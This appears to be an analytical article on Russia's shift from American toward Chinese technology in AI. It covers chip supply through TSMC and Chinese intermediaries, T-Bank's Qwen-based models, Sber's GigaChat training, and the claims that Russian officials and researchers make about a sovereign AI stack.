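Russia has reduced its dependence on American technology partly by relying more on China. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes this shift in both hardware and software. Russia designed its own Elbrus and Baikal processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them and stopped deliveries after the invasion of Ukraine. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors remained in Taiwan. The Russian government looked into moving production to China, but Chinese manufacturers refused for fear of American sanctions.

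In AI, the clearest case is T-Bank, one of Russia's most technically advanced private companies. It built its T-Lite and T-Pro language models by further training Alibaba's Qwen on Russian data. T-Bank says this saved up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. With savings like that, many companies would choose a Chinese base model even without sanctions.

The Russia Program goes too far when it claims that Russian companies can fine-tune models but can't train them from scratch. It also cites reports that models from Sber and Yandex are retrained Chinese ones. Sber probably did train at least GigaChat 3.5 Ultra from scratch, though the evidence isn't conclusive. It published the base model and checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. The model also differs from DeepSeek V3.2 in size and internal design, so it can't simply be a renamed copy.

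Sber did borrow ideas. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek invented and published. Relying on a published method is much safer than relying on a supplier's chips, since nobody can withdraw the method.

Russia has no such safety with chips. T-invariant reports that the American chips in Moscow State University's AI supercomputer came through a middleman in China and that VTB's new GPUs were made there, so both buyers need Chinese cooperation to get more. T-invariant's sources say that only a narrow circle can use the university's new machine. Other scientists there have to use an older supercomputer that often breaks down.

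Data centres are a further constraint. According to The Russia Program, banks including Sber reported in November 2024 that they were struggling to find sites in Moscow and St Petersburg, and finding land for a 60-megawatt centre could take up to three years. The Russia Program wants Washington to keep American open models available to Russian civilian developers, so the shift towards Chinese models supports its case. But the T-Bank models are public, and anyone can confirm that they are based on Qwen.

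### The case for doing it at home

Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI development at Sber, gave his reasons for not building on Chinese models in an interview with TNGlobal. The most expensive stage of making a language model is pre-training, when the model learns from a huge and varied collection of text. Frolov argues that a company must control this stage to control the final product. He compares someone else's trained model to a program without its source code, which is difficult and risky to change. He says that adapting such a model damages the knowledge it already has. He also warns that access to open models could end at any time, or that their developers might stop releasing new versions.

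Frolov is right about new versions, though a company can keep any model it has already downloaded. His claim about damaged knowledge is probably too strong. Careless fine-tuning can make a model forget things, but T-Bank and AIRI have both adapted Qwen models with useful results. His better argument is that a company that has done its own pre-training knows how to do it again.

Oseledets agrees that Russia needs this skill, for much the same reason. In Sklyuev's interview he also argues that better methods can make up for some of the missing compute. One of his examples is CADENA, which Kuznetsov's laboratory developed with Sber AI and a team led by Anton Konushin. CADENA turns a scan of a machine part into an editable computer model one operation at a time, checking after each step how far the result still differs from the scan. On a specialised test it recovered 91% of the volume, compared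 with 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for specialised ones.

His other example is OCC-RAG, a pair of small models that answer questions using only the documents a user provides. Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), including Oseledets, argue in *OCC-RAG* that a model doesn't need to be very large to learn to stick to its sources, given the right training. The larger OCC-RAG model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 81.4% on ConFiQA, which tests whether a model follows the provided text instead of its memory. A Qwen model more than twice its size scored 74.1%. The Qwen model did better on two tests that require combining several facts, scoring 67.1% to OCC-RAG's 60.9% on one and 41.5% to 38.2% on the other.

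Efficient methods can therefore help a small model beat a larger one on a narrow task, though Oseledets says his comparisons cover only certain tasks and tests. But the model's page, occ-ai's *OCC RAG 1.7B*, shows that its developers started from one of Alibaba's Qwen base models, then trained it on about 3.25 million questions and answers produced with the help of a larger model. This is a sensible way to save chips, but it relies on a Chinese company for the stage that needs the most computing power, so greater efficiency can mean less sovereignty.

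Efficient methods help Russia build more with what it has, but a foreign laboratory with a hundred times as many chips can use them too, especially if Russian researchers publish them. These methods will close the gap only if Russian researchers find improvements faster than others can copy them.

Vedyakhin makes the broadest claim, that the Alliance's members had from the beginning built their language models as a "sovereign stack" that did not depend on outside suppliers. He was responding in July 2026 to a Chinese outlet that asked what would happen if China restricted access to its best models. Russia would probably not lose access completely, he said, though access might become "more regulated", according to AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks* (2026). The account lists T-Bank's T-Lite and T-Pro as evidence of how mature Russian AI had become.

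T-Bank built those models on Qwen. Vedyakhin's description fits Sber's language models fairly well, but it is wrong about the Alliance as a whole. If China stopped publishing new models, T-Bank would need another base model for its next generation or the money to train its own. Sber could keep training GigaChat until it needed more chips, which it would have to get from abroad because no factory in Russia can make them.
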